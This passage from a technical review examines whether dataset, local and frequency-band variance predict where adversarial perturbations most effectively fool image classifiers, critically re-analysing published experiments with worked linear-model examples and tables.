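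The most important missing experiment is a control that attacks randomly chosen pixels. In the linear model, an attack on a random 5 per cent of the values at 8/255 is as strong as an attack on the whole image at 0.4/255. If the gradients are Gaussian and the attack selects the 5 per cent of values with the largest gradients, the equivalent is 1.2/255. If ViT-B/16 already fails on most images at 0.4/255, attacks on random pixels would also succeed often, and the maps would explain little of the high success rates. A random success rate of 50 per cent would mean that all six methods find sensitive pixels. A rate of 95 per cent would mean that SEAMS selects pixels that are less sensitive than average. A random control would be especially informative on DeiT-III-B/16, where the results are further from 100 per cent.

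Trędowicz and colleagues also left out the loss gradient, which gives the ideal ranking in a linear model. It would serve as an upper benchmark, just as random pixels serve as a lower one.

### The comparison still missing

A literature search found no experiment that ran the same masked attack on one model with pixels chosen by variance, by high saliency, by low saliency and at random, though one may exist. The experiment by Hu and colleagues and the GreedyPixel experiment came closest, but neither ranked pixels by variance.

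Attacking the least-salient pixels as well would make the test much more informative. If gradients follow a Gaussian distribution, the smallest 5 per cent of values by magnitude contribute only 0.2 per cent of the summed gradient magnitude, while the largest 5 per cent contribute 14.7 per cent. At a budget of 8/255, an attack on the bottom 5 per cent would be as strong as an attack on the whole image at about 0.016/255, which should almost never succeed. If an attack on the least-salient pixels did nearly as well as one on the most salient, the map would be a poor guide to sensitivity, at least at that budget.

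The masks also need similar shapes. A random 5 per cent of pixels is scattered over nearly all of a transformer's 196 patches, while a smooth saliency map may select pixels from only ten or twenty. A second control could move the saliency mask to another part of the image without changing its shape. An experiment needs about 430 images per mask to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90 and 95 per cent if each mask gets its own images, though it may need fewer if all the masks share the same ones.

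Comparing attacks on objects with attacks on backgrounds would test the common assumption that perturbations work best on the object the model is recognising. In the closest work, *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) segmented CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images into regions and searched each region for pixels where a one-pixel attack would succeed. They found vulnerable pixels scattered across different regions, and a region's robustness varied with how much meaningful content it contained. The scatter is consistent with Karmon and colleagues' successful attacks using patches in the corners of images. But one-pixel attacks change a pixel by a very large amount, so these results may not carry over to attacks that change many pixels by at most 8/255 each.

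An object and its background usually differ in area, so the choice of norm can determine which looks more vulnerable. Suppose an object covers a quarter of an image and each of its values has a gradient of size 2, while each background value has a gradient of size 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget, attacking the whole background is 1.5 times as effective as attacking the whole object, because the background has three times as many values. Under an ℓ2 budget, attacking the object is about 15 per cent more effective. A fair test of location would let the attack change the same number of pixels in each region.

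## Variance across a dataset

Unlike a saliency map, dataset variance can be computed without access to the model. Researchers have drawn two opposite predictions from it. One is that perturbations work best on the features that vary most, because those features carry the most information. The other is that perturbations work best in directions where natural images hardly vary, because the training data do little to constrain the model there.

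### High-variance features carry more information

In *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020) define an attack without reference to any particular classifier. Their attacker alters the data to minimise its mutual information with some quantity of interest, which is the amount by which seeing the data reduces uncertainty about that quantity.

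They conclude from one of their theorems that an attacker who may change only k variables should choose the k with the largest variances. The theorem assumes that the variables are independent and Gaussian, that the quantity of interest is the variables themselves, and that the attacker can change the chosen variables by any amount.

Such an attacker can replace a variable with an unrelated random value and so remove everything it reveals. It makes sense to start with the variables that reveal most. If a sensor measures a Gaussian variable of variance v with noise of variance s², the reading carries

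$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{v}{s^2}\right)$$

bits of information about the variable. With noise of variance 1, a variable of variance 100 carries 3.3 bits and a variable of variance 1 carries 0.5. Yi and colleagues leave noise out of this theorem. Strictly, a continuous variable observed without noise or rounding reveals an infinite amount about itself, whatever its variance, so their ranking makes sense only with some noise or rounding. It also has to be the same for every variable. If the noise variances were 100 for the first variable and 0.01 for the second, the two figures would swap, and the attacker should choose the variable that varies less.

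Pixels are not independent. If two pixels always have the same value, erasing one removes no information, however much that pixel varies. Yi and colleagues find that attacks are much harder when the data contain many copies of the same information. Principal components are uncorrelated, so they fit the theorem better than pixels do.

The assumption of unlimited changes is a bigger problem, since adversarial perturbations are small. Erasing a variable of variance 100 takes changes with an average square of 100. In another theorem, Yi and colleagues limit the average squared size of the whole perturbation to D. The best attack then spends the following share on component i, whose variance is σᵢ²:

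$$D_i = \min(\sigma_i^2, \tau), \qquad \sum_i D_i = D$$

Here τ is the level at which the shares add up to D. For variances of 9, 4 and 1 and a budget of 5, the shares are 2, 2 and 1, so the attack erases the lowest-variance component and splits the rest of the budget equally between the other two. With a budget of 1.5, each component gets 0.5. An attacker with a small budget therefore has no reason to favour high-variance components, even if the aim is to destroy information.

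An attacker who wants a wrong classification has a different aim from one who wants to remove information. The overall brightness of photographs varies a great deal but probably reveals little about whether they show cats or dogs, so erasing it could remove a lot of information without changing many classifications. Yi and colleagues tested their theory in simulations without images, none of which covered the theorem about k variables.

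### Directions in which the data hardly vary

The opposite prediction starts from the idea that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. The difference between these two numbers is the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that a classifier can label the whole surface correctly and still make mistakes just off it. With a higher codimension, more directions lead off the surface, so an attacker has more ways to reach those mistakes.

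One test of the argument used points from two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, one circle for each class. The circles lay in a plane within a space that had extra dimensions, along which the data did not vary. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of extra dimensions (the codimension) grew. The gap between the circles never changed, so the extra vulnerability must come from the added directions. A likely reason is that training never adjusts the first-layer weights attached to an input that is always 0, so those weights keep their random starting values.

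The choice of classifier matters too. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, on the networks' adversarial examples, and its accuracy was essentially perfect. Moving a point a distance h straight out of the plane adds h² to its squared distance from every training example, so the closest example stays the same. Although both classifiers were trained on data with the same variances, only the networks were vulnerable in the directions without variance.

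Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured how closely the perturbations from a one-step gradient attack lined up with the normal space, the set of directions perpendicular to the circle. They did not compare the perturbations with random directions, but geometry gives the figures for that comparison:

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
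| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | almost 100% |

In high codimension, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to the manifold, so the measurement is weak evidence that attacks favor the normal space. At codimension 500, random directions would be slightly closer to it than the attacks are. The difference between attacks and random directions is large at codimension 1, but the only perpendicular direction there is radial, towards or away from the other circle, and the data vary a lot along it. A perturbation can therefore be perpendicular to the manifold without following a low-variance direction of the dataset.

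Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran a similar test on images. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and other distortions, so they knew the manifold exactly. For each adversarial example from a PGD attack, they searched for the nearest undisturbed version of the same letter in the same font. The search almost always returned the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, using the 50 nearest training images to approximate the manifold.

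Random perturbations would have given much the same result. A 28 by 28 image has 784 directions, so a random perturbation would keep about 97 per cent of its length outside these fifty. The distortions of a single letter cover even fewer directions.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which is more convincing. Suppose that training has made the loss g the same at every image on the manifold near x. For a nearby image x′ on the manifold,

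$$0 = g(x') - g(x) \approx \nabla g(x)\cdot(x' - x)$$

so the gradient has no component along the manifold, and a gradient attack has to leave it. But a nearly constant loss doesn't imply a nearly constant margin. With two classes, raising the correct class's probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.0009, while the margin between the logits grows from 6.9 to 9.2. Directions along the manifold may therefore matter to an attacker even where the loss looks flat. The argument also narrows the search very little, since a 50-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space leaves 734 perpendicular directions.

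Attacks can succeed without leaving the manifold. Stutz and colleagues searched only among images that a generative model could produce, and found adversarial examples with meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail. These were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on two concentric high-dimensional spheres and found adversarial examples on the spheres. Points spread evenly over a sphere vary equally in every direction, so dataset variance could not have predicted where to attack.

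Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a reason why training would produce steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold. In their account, training first pulls the boundary between classes close to the manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples so that each training image is on the correct side. Steeper perpendicular gradients allow shallower dimples. They note that earlier experiments used synthetic data or small datasets, and report support from natural images as well. They also expect adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, to deepen the dimples and give the gradient a larger component along the manifold. If so, low-variance directions would be a poorer guide to attacking adversarially trained models.

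### Why variance alone cannot decide

Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, shows why neither prediction holds in general. Suppose that each feature follows a Gaussian distribution within each of two classes, A and B, with the same variance vᵢ in both but different means. The classifier compares how probable the input is under each class. Subtracting the exponents of the two Gaussians cancels the squared terms, and for independent features this leaves

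$$\log\frac{p(x \mid B)}{p(x \mid A)} = \sum_i w_i x_i + \text{constant}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\mu_i^B - \mu_i^A}{v_i}$$

The weight wᵢ is the difference between the class means divided by the variance within the classes. It gives the change in the score per unit of change in the feature, which is the sensitivity that the linear margin formula uses. Four features show what can happen:

| Feature | Difference between class means | Variance within classes | Weight |
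|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Features 2 and 3 have the same variance, but of the two, only feature 2 affects the score. The score is equally sensitive to features 2 and 4, although their variances differ by a factor of 100.

Dataset variance also includes the difference between the classes. If the classes are equally common, it equals the variance within classes plus a quarter of the squared difference between the means. For the four features, this gives 1.25, 0.0125, 0.01 and 26. The two smallest values now differ slightly, but their features still have weights of 10 and 0.

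Low-variance features are the most sensitive when the class difference shrinks more slowly than the variance. Feature 2 has 1/100 the variance of feature 1 but 1/10 the class difference, so its weight is ten times as large. Its variance and class difference are both 1/100 of feature 4's, so those two features have the same weight. Predicting sensitivity from variance therefore requires labels, to measure how the class difference changes with variance.

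Correlation makes the variance of a single pixel even less informative. For example, two neighbouring pixels might each have a variance of 1 within classes and a correlation of 0.9. If the first pixel's mean differs by 1 between the classes and the second pixel's mean doesn't differ, discriminant analysis gives them weights of 5.3 and −4.7. The second pixel contains no information about the class by itself, but subtracting it removes most of the variation that the two pixels share.

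The principal components of these two pixels are their sum and difference. Scaled to unit length, these components have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, and the class means differ by 0.71 along both. The weight is 0.37 on the sum and 7.1 on the difference, so the low-variance component is 19 times as sensitive. The low-variance prediction works well for the components in this example, but the pixels' own variances don't distinguish one pixel from the other.

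### How regularisation changes the ranking

Regularisation penalises large weights during training, which mostly affects features with little variance. A common version of discriminant analysis adds a constant λ to each variance, so the weight becomes the class difference divided by vᵢ + λ. With λ = 0.1, the weights of the four features are 0.91, 0.91, 0 and 9.1. Feature 2 is now a tenth as sensitive as feature 4, whereas the two were equally sensitive without regularisation, even though the data and their variances have not changed.

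*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) demonstrates this with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide gap between two classes. Under strong regularisation, high-variance components dominated the classifier's weights. As the regularisation weakened, low-variance components became more important and the adversarial examples moved closer to the original images. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) describes this effect as regularisation controlling the tilt of the boundary between classes.

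The linear support vector machine's boundary never tilted along directions with no variance, because the machine builds its weights from the training examples and so gives no weight to a direction in which they don't vary. The networks in the circles experiment, however, became more vulnerable in such directions. Whitening the data, which rescales every principal component to the same variance, made the support vector machine's boundary tilt strongly towards components that originally had very little variance.

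### The dispute over principal components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients on low-variance principal components. They computed the components from training data, whitened each test image, and measured the variance among its last coefficients. They used the 2,500th of 3,072 onwards for CIFAR-10 and the 700th of 784 onwards for MNIST.

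They tested whether this one number could distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an adversarial image scores higher than a clean one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 92.8% |
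| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Whitening greatly magnifies changes in low-variance components. A change of 0.01 moves a component with a standard deviation of 0.0001 by 100 standard deviations, but moves one with a standard deviation of 1 by only 0.01 standard deviations. Random noise would stand out for the same reason, since about 19 per cent of its squared size would fall in the last 573 CIFAR-10 components. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report testing random noise. Their results show that the perturbations differ from natural images, but not that attacks favour low-variance components or that the model is especially sensitive to changes in them.

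They also tried to make adversarial images whose late coefficients had a normal variance. The search failed on every MNIST digit and on 92 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. This seems to suggest that attacks need the low-variance components, but another search method might have succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the MNIST test with their own ℓ2 attack. They found the same excess in the late components and traced it to the edges of the images. The border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always 0, and the last 74 components, which consist mainly of those pixels, together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Adversarial images have slightly positive values there, which stand out against the zeros of natural digits. This shows that changing pixels that hardly ever vary was of some use in the attack, but not that the model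 is more sensitive to them than to central ones.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. Perturbation size may explain much of the disagreement. An FGSM step of 10/255 on all 3,072 values has an ℓ2 norm of about 2.2, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of only 0.169 on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network in another of their experiments. A detector can easily miss a perturbation that small and still catch one 13 times as large.

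Carlini and Wagner also evaded the detector with an attack restricted to the first, high-variance components. Attacks on MNIST can therefore succeed without changing the low-variance components.

Carlini and Wagner then tested a defence that discards the low-variance components. If attacks relied on those components, a model trained without them should be much harder to fool. They trained 26 fully connected networks on the first K components of MNIST, with K between 9 and 784. The most robust network used 25 components, and attacks on it needed nearly three times as much ℓ2 distortion as attacks on the network that used all 784. But it was still easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network. A convolutional network given images projected onto the leading components was no more robust than one without the defence.

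Godfrey and colleagues' scaling rule predicts that restricting an attack on a fixed linear model to 25 random patterns out of 784 would raise the required ℓ2 distortion by a factor of about 5.6. The smaller increases here suggest that the high-variance components may be more sensitive than average. The comparison is loose because Carlini and Wagner trained a new network for each set of components, and a network can learn to rely more on the components it still has.

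The low-variance claim was still in use after this criticism. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) proposes a detector for CIFAR-10 that randomly alters an image along its least significant components, on the grounds that adversarial noise mainly lies there. It argues that people would notice noise in the most significant components. That might give an attacker a reason to avoid those components, but it doesn't show that the model is less sensitive to them.

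### Testing the prediction on a current model

The principal-component experiments are about ten years old and used networks that are small by current standards, so it is unclear how well their results apply to today's models. A direct test would keep one trained model fixed and restrict the same ℓ2 attack to the highest-variance components, the lowest-variance components, or an equal number of random patterns. Variance would be a useful guide if the attack needed a clearly smaller budget in the highest- or lowest-variance components than in the random patterns. An ℓ∞ budget would complicate the test, because clipping individual pixels moves the perturbation out of the chosen components.

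Computing every principal component for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels would require a covariance matrix with about 23 billion entries. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) avoids this by computing the components from the rows of a single image, which makes the method practical for ImageNet. However, those components describe variation within one image rather than across the dataset.

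The test takes much less computation for individual pixels, because the ranking needs only one variance per pixel. A large and varied collection of photographs may give nearly the same variance at every position, in which case the ranking would be little better than a random order. On MNIST the variances differ widely, but a mask that avoids the border would also cover the digit, so the fairest random control would draw only from pixels that sometimes contain ink.

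## Variance among neighbouring pixels

Local variance gives each image its own ranking of pixels, unlike dataset variance. Many attacks use it, but mainly to hide the perturbation from people. There is much less evidence on whether models are also more sensitive in textured areas.

### What people notice

People notice a change less easily in a busy part of an image than in a flat one, an effect vision researchers call contrast masking. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, illustrate it by changing ten pixels of a photograph by the same amount, first on a cluttered desk and then on a plain black bag. Only the changes on the bag are easy to see. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses the same effect, scaling its perturbations by an estimate of the smallest change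 a person can perceive at each pixel, which rises with local contrast.

However, attacks can also change flat areas. The attack in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) keeps the perturbation smooth there and lets it become noisy only in textured areas.

The visibility of a change to people is a poor guide to its effect on a model. *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision* (2021) looked for distortions that image classifiers tolerate, and found some with a typical size of about a third of the brightness range, which anyone would notice. Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, can change a model's output even when people can barely see them.

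### Misclassification per unit of visibility

Luo and colleagues measure texture by the standard deviation SD of a pixel and its eight neighbours. They define the pixel's "perturbation sensitivity" as 1/SD, which describes how much attention a change attracts from people, not how the model responds. The visibility of a whole perturbation is then

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{\text{SD}_i}$$

The attack is targeted and aims to widen the gap between the target class's probability and the highest probability among the other classes. Each pixel's priority is the gradient of this gap multiplied by SD, which measures the gain in misclassification per unit of visibility. In the experiments, the attack changed the 20 pixels with the highest priority by 0.01 each, recomputed the priorities, and repeated these steps until it succeeded or D reached a limit.

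Here are a flat and a textured patch:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.53 & 0.50 \\ 0.47 & 0.50 & 0.47 \\ 0.50 & 0.53 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.8 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.5 & 0.8 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both have a mean of 0.5. In the flat patch, four values differ from the mean by 0.03, so the variance is 4 × 0.0009/9 = 0.0004 and SD is 0.02. The differences in the textured patch are ten times as large, so SD is 0.2. Suppose the gap has a gradient of 3 at the centre of the flat patch and 1 at the centre of the textured one:

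| | Flat patch | Textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility per unit of change (1/SD) | 50 | 5 |
| Gradient of the gap | 3 | 1 |
| Priority | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Gain from a change of 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gain from a change with visibility 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Ranking by gradient would select the flat pixel, but Luo and colleagues' attack selects the textured one. Changing the textured pixel has only a third of the effect of an equal change to the flat pixel. For the same visibility, however, the textured pixel can change by 0.1 and the flat one by only 0.01, so changing the textured pixel has the larger effect.

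On CIFAR-10, the average visibility was 51.98 for this attack and 92.25 for JSMA. That is weak evidence for the method, because the attack was designed to keep this quantity low. Luo and colleagues also didn't test their attack without the factor SD, so the effect of the weighting alone is unknown. The formula gives any change in a perfectly flat patch infinite visibility, because SD is 0 there. The black backgrounds of MNIST digits are full of such patches, yet the paper reports finite averages for MNIST even for FGSM, which normally changes the background. The calculation must have included some correction that the paper doesn't describe.

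### Limits based on local deviation

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein use local variation to limit how far each pixel may change. They compute the standard deviation of a pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, do the same vertically, and take the square root of the smaller result. The attack may then multiply a colour value by any factor between 1 − κσ and 1 + κσ, where σ is that square root and κ sets the overall strength.

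With κ = 0.4, as in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, the centre of the textured patch could change by 0.075 and the centre of the flat one by 0.024. The ratio is about 3, compared with 10 for Luo and colleagues. The two methods differ more on straight edges. In a patch whose three rows are all 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, the 3 by 3 standard deviation is 0.28, so by Luo and colleagues' formula a change at the centre would be hard to see. Croce and Hein's method allows no change there, because the centre's vertical neighbours are identical to it and σ is therefore 0. Croce and Hein argue that people easily spot changes along exactly horizontal or vertical edges.

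The next table gives the accuracy under attack of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which was about 88 per cent accurate on clean images. CornerSearch is the paper's search method and uses only the model's output scores.

| Allowed changes | CornerSearch | PGD version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels, any colour | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 pixels, within the local limits | 52.4% | 27.6% |

The limited attacks did far less damage despite having ten times as many pixels. The drop can't be attributed to location, because the budgets also differ. The limits make each change much smaller and scale a pixel's three colour channels together instead of letting the attack choose any colour. Croce and Hein also tried a third attack with the same cap on every pixel, which would have been a more useful comparison, but they show only example images from it and don't report its success rates.

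Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, used an edge filter to limit changes more tightly in smooth regions. They report that misclassification remained relatively easy, even when they targeted a particular wrong class, though they had expected the limit to make it harder. Kamegawa, Kimura and colleagues, in *A method to generate adversarial examples based on color variety*, scaled JSMA's changes by local variance on CIFAR-10 and report about the same success as JSMA with smaller changes. Both results may simply mean that the original attacks changed pixels more than necessary. JSMA pushes pixels to full brightness, which is often a larger change than misclassification requires.

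### Variance-weighted FGSM

Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022) come closer to a comparison at equal budget in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*. They scale Croce and Hein's map of σ so that its squared values add up to 1, then multiply the perturbation from an existing attack by the scaled map.

They observed that weighting considerably reduced the success rate at a fixed attack strength, though they give no figures. This scaling makes a large fall unavoidable. On a 299 by 299 pixel image, the root-mean-square value of the map is 1/299, so the weighted perturbation is about 299 times smaller unless the attacker raises ε to compensate. The fall therefore doesn't show that textured areas are worse places to attack.

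Karli and colleagues then adjusted ε to reach the same success rate with and without the weighting. They measured visibility with LPIPS, a distance that uses a neural network calibrated to human judgements. For FGSM against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-type images, the results were:

| Success rate | ℓ2, plain | ℓ2, weighted | LPIPS × 100, plain | LPIPS × 100, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
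| 40% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The weighted attack needed 13 to 18 per cent more ℓ2 distortion but had roughly half the LPIPS distance. The weighting therefore makes the perturbation less visible, but at an equal ℓ2 budget the attack would have succeeded less often. The trade-off was worse for iterative FGSM, where ℓ2 rose by 28 to 33 per cent and LPIPS fell by only about a fifth. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on Inception v3, ℓ2 rose from 0.38 to 0.45 and LPIPS didn't improve.

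The cost doesn't imply that models are less sensitive to texture. In the linear model, if the map is unrelated to the size of the gradient, weighting FGSM raises the required ℓ2 norm by the factor

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{mean of } \sigma^2}}{\text{mean of } \sigma}$$

If half the pixels have a map value of 1 and the other half 3, the factor is √5/2, an increase of 12 per cent. So the unevenness of the map alone could explain most of the increase in the table. If the real maps are much more uneven than this, the increase was smaller than expected from their unevenness alone, and the model must be more sensitive in textured areas. Karli and colleagues don't report how uneven their maps were.

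The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence that models are more sensitive to perturbations in textured regions. Weighted FGSM needed slightly less ℓ2 distortion than unweighted FGSM at success rates of 40 and 50 per cent, and slightly more at 30 and 60 per cent. Uneven weighting increases the distortion needed unless it favours pixels with larger gradients, so even equal distortion would suggest that textured pixels had larger gradients on average. However, the differences are small, and the loss can be far from linear over FGSM's single step at the larger budgets.

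### Are models more sensitive at edges?

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, came close to testing this directly. They darkened the edges of 5,000 ImageNet-type images by subtracting the output of an edge filter, and compared this with darkening every pixel by a random amount, keeping the ℓ2 size of the two changes equal. The random darkening caused more errors on VGG-13, about as many on ResNet-50, and slightly fewer on Inception v3, so targeting edges did not consistently cause more errors.

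However, neither change was optimised. Darkening a region evenly shifts a linear model's output in proportion to the sum of the region's weights, so positive and negative weights cancel. Darkening two pixels with weights of 5 and −5 equally has no combined effect, but an attacker can exploit both by darkening one and brightening the other. Edges could therefore be very sensitive to attack without showing unusual sensitivity in this test.

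Warnecke and Rieck also trained small filters whose output, added to the image, causes misclassification. These filters barely change flat areas. The nine weights of one ResNet-50 filter add up to only 0.10, although their magnitudes total 6.32, so a uniform patch gives an output close to zero. This does not necessarily mean that textured areas are better targets, because a filter can only make a uniform patch uniformly brighter or darker, whereas PGD can change each pixel separately.

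Attacks that minimise the ℓ2 norm are more informative, because in a linear model they change each pixel in proportion to its gradient. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compared perturbations with image edges for a small vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet. The perturbations from Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, another attack that seeks small changes, followed the edges more closely than those from FGSM and PGD. This suggests that gradients are larger at edges. But the paper only plots the correlations, and its text and figure caption define them differently. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) also reports, based on visual inspection, that most of its attack's changes fell on object edges.

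*OTI* (2026) reports that images with weaker textures and lower contrast tend to be easier to attack across various attacks, tasks and datasets. Within a single image, textured pixels could still be the more sensitive ones. For example, if a linear model's score is proportional to contrast, halving the contrast halves the margin and leaves every weight unchanged. The attack then needs only half the budget, but the ranking of the pixels by sensitivity does not change.

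### Spending the budget on effect instead

Shirian and Vadaei's attack in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) makes the opposite trade-off to variance weighting, succeeding more often but distorting images more visibly. It may change colour values by 4/255 on average and by roughly 12/255 at most. It gets a reward for putting more of the perturbation where the clean image's gradient is above average, and a penalty for putting it elsewhere. On ten models trained to resist attacks, it beat the best of three comparison attacks under the same limits by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. Its distortion was more visible even among images on which both attacks succeeded.

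They tested what the map contributes by shuffling it, which keeps its values but moves them to random places, and by inverting it so that it favours low gradients. The success rates on one set of reference runs were:

| Map that guides the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Inverted gradient | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Shuffled gradient | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
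| Gradient | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

The true map beat the shuffled one by 5 to 10 points, which is good evidence that the clean gradient helps locate sensitive pixels. The shuffled map also beat no map, which is harder to explain by location. In a linear model, a random uneven allocation does no better on average than an even one with the same total change. The unguided attacks spread their changes almost evenly and probably made poor use of the budget. Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge that an existing attack designed for ℓ1 budgets is stronger than theirs.

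The same experiment could test local variance, with a map of σ replacing the gradient map and a shuffled σ map as the control. If the true σ map gave a higher success rate than the shuffled one at the same budget, texture would predict where the model is sensitive as well as where people fail to notice changes.

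## Variance by spatial frequency

Band variance could at best predict which wave patterns an attacker should add to an image, because unlike dataset variance and local variance, it doesn't rank pixels. In the most direct test, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how three ImageNet classifiers respond to noise at each frequency (*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*).

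### From blocks to bands

Liu and colleagues first convert the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels, Cb and Cr, which describe how blue and how red a pixel is relative to its brightness. They then apply the discrete cosine transform to each 8 by 8 block in each channel. If f(x, y) is the value at position (x, y), with x and y running from 0 to 7, the coefficient at frequency (u, v) is

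$$C(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,a_u a_v \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where a₀ is 1/√2 and every other a is 1. The frequencies u and v also run from 0 to 7, so 64 pixel values become 64 coefficients, and the transform loses no information. C(0, 0) is eight times the block's average, and C(7, 7) is the weight of a fine pattern that resembles a checkerboard.

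A 224 by 224 image has 784 blocks, so each channel gives a table with 784 rows and 64 columns. Band variance is the variance down one column, so it measures a single frequency across all blocks, regardless of their position. The squares of the coefficients in a row, leaving out C(0, 0), add up to 64 times the variance of that block's pixels. A row therefore gives a form of local variance, which shows where the variation is but not its frequency.

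A block of two pixels, for example, has a coarse coefficient, which is the sum of the pixels divided by √2, and a fine coefficient, which is their difference divided by √2. Across the blocks (0.5, 0.7), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.8, 1.0), the coarse coefficient has a variance of 0.12. The fine coefficient has a variance of zero because the step in brightness is the same in every block. A texture that repeats identically in every block therefore adds nothing to the variance. In photographs the fine coefficients usually average about zero, so their variance mostly reflects how strong the fine detail is.

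### Noise in one band at a time

Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of equal strength to one coefficient in every block, converted the result back to pixels, and kept the change within a fixed budget. They recorded the model's cross-entropy loss on 1,000 ImageNet images and repeated the test for each frequency and channel. They then calculated Pearson's correlation between the loss and the band variance of clean images. This correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line.

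| Channel | ViT-B-32 | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Colour, Cb | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Colour, Cr | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

The paper reports a strong and significant positive correlation for standard models such as ResNet-50 and ViT-B-32, a vision transformer, but this is wrong for brightness on ResNet-50, where the correlation is close to zero (p = 0.80). The p-values match a sample of 64 frequencies, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.21 to 0.28 for the ResNet-50 brightness correlation.

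Liu and colleagues give little weight to the negative colour correlations on the adversarially trained model, because colour noise raises the loss much less than brightness noise on all three models. But by the same argument, the colour correlations of 0.91 and 0.96 on ResNet-50 should also count for little. Judged on brightness alone, band variance predicted sensitivity on two of the three models.

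Even the high correlations may mean little, because both curves fall from low to high frequencies. If one curve shrank by 10 per cent from each band to the next and another by 5 per cent, their correlation over 64 bands would be 0.96, equal to the highest value in the table, whatever made each one fall. Neighbouring frequencies also tend to have similar values, so the 64 points are not independent and the very small p-values for the high correlations overstate the evidence. A better test would compare bands of similar frequency, such as horizontal and vertical waves of the same width, and check whether the model is more sensitive to the one that varies more.

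### Earlier Fourier measurements

Older work found almost the opposite pattern. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave pattern at a time to whole images, always with the same ℓ2 norm, and mapped the error rates. Normally trained models were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, where natural images have most of their energy. Taken at face value, this means models are least sensitive where images vary most.

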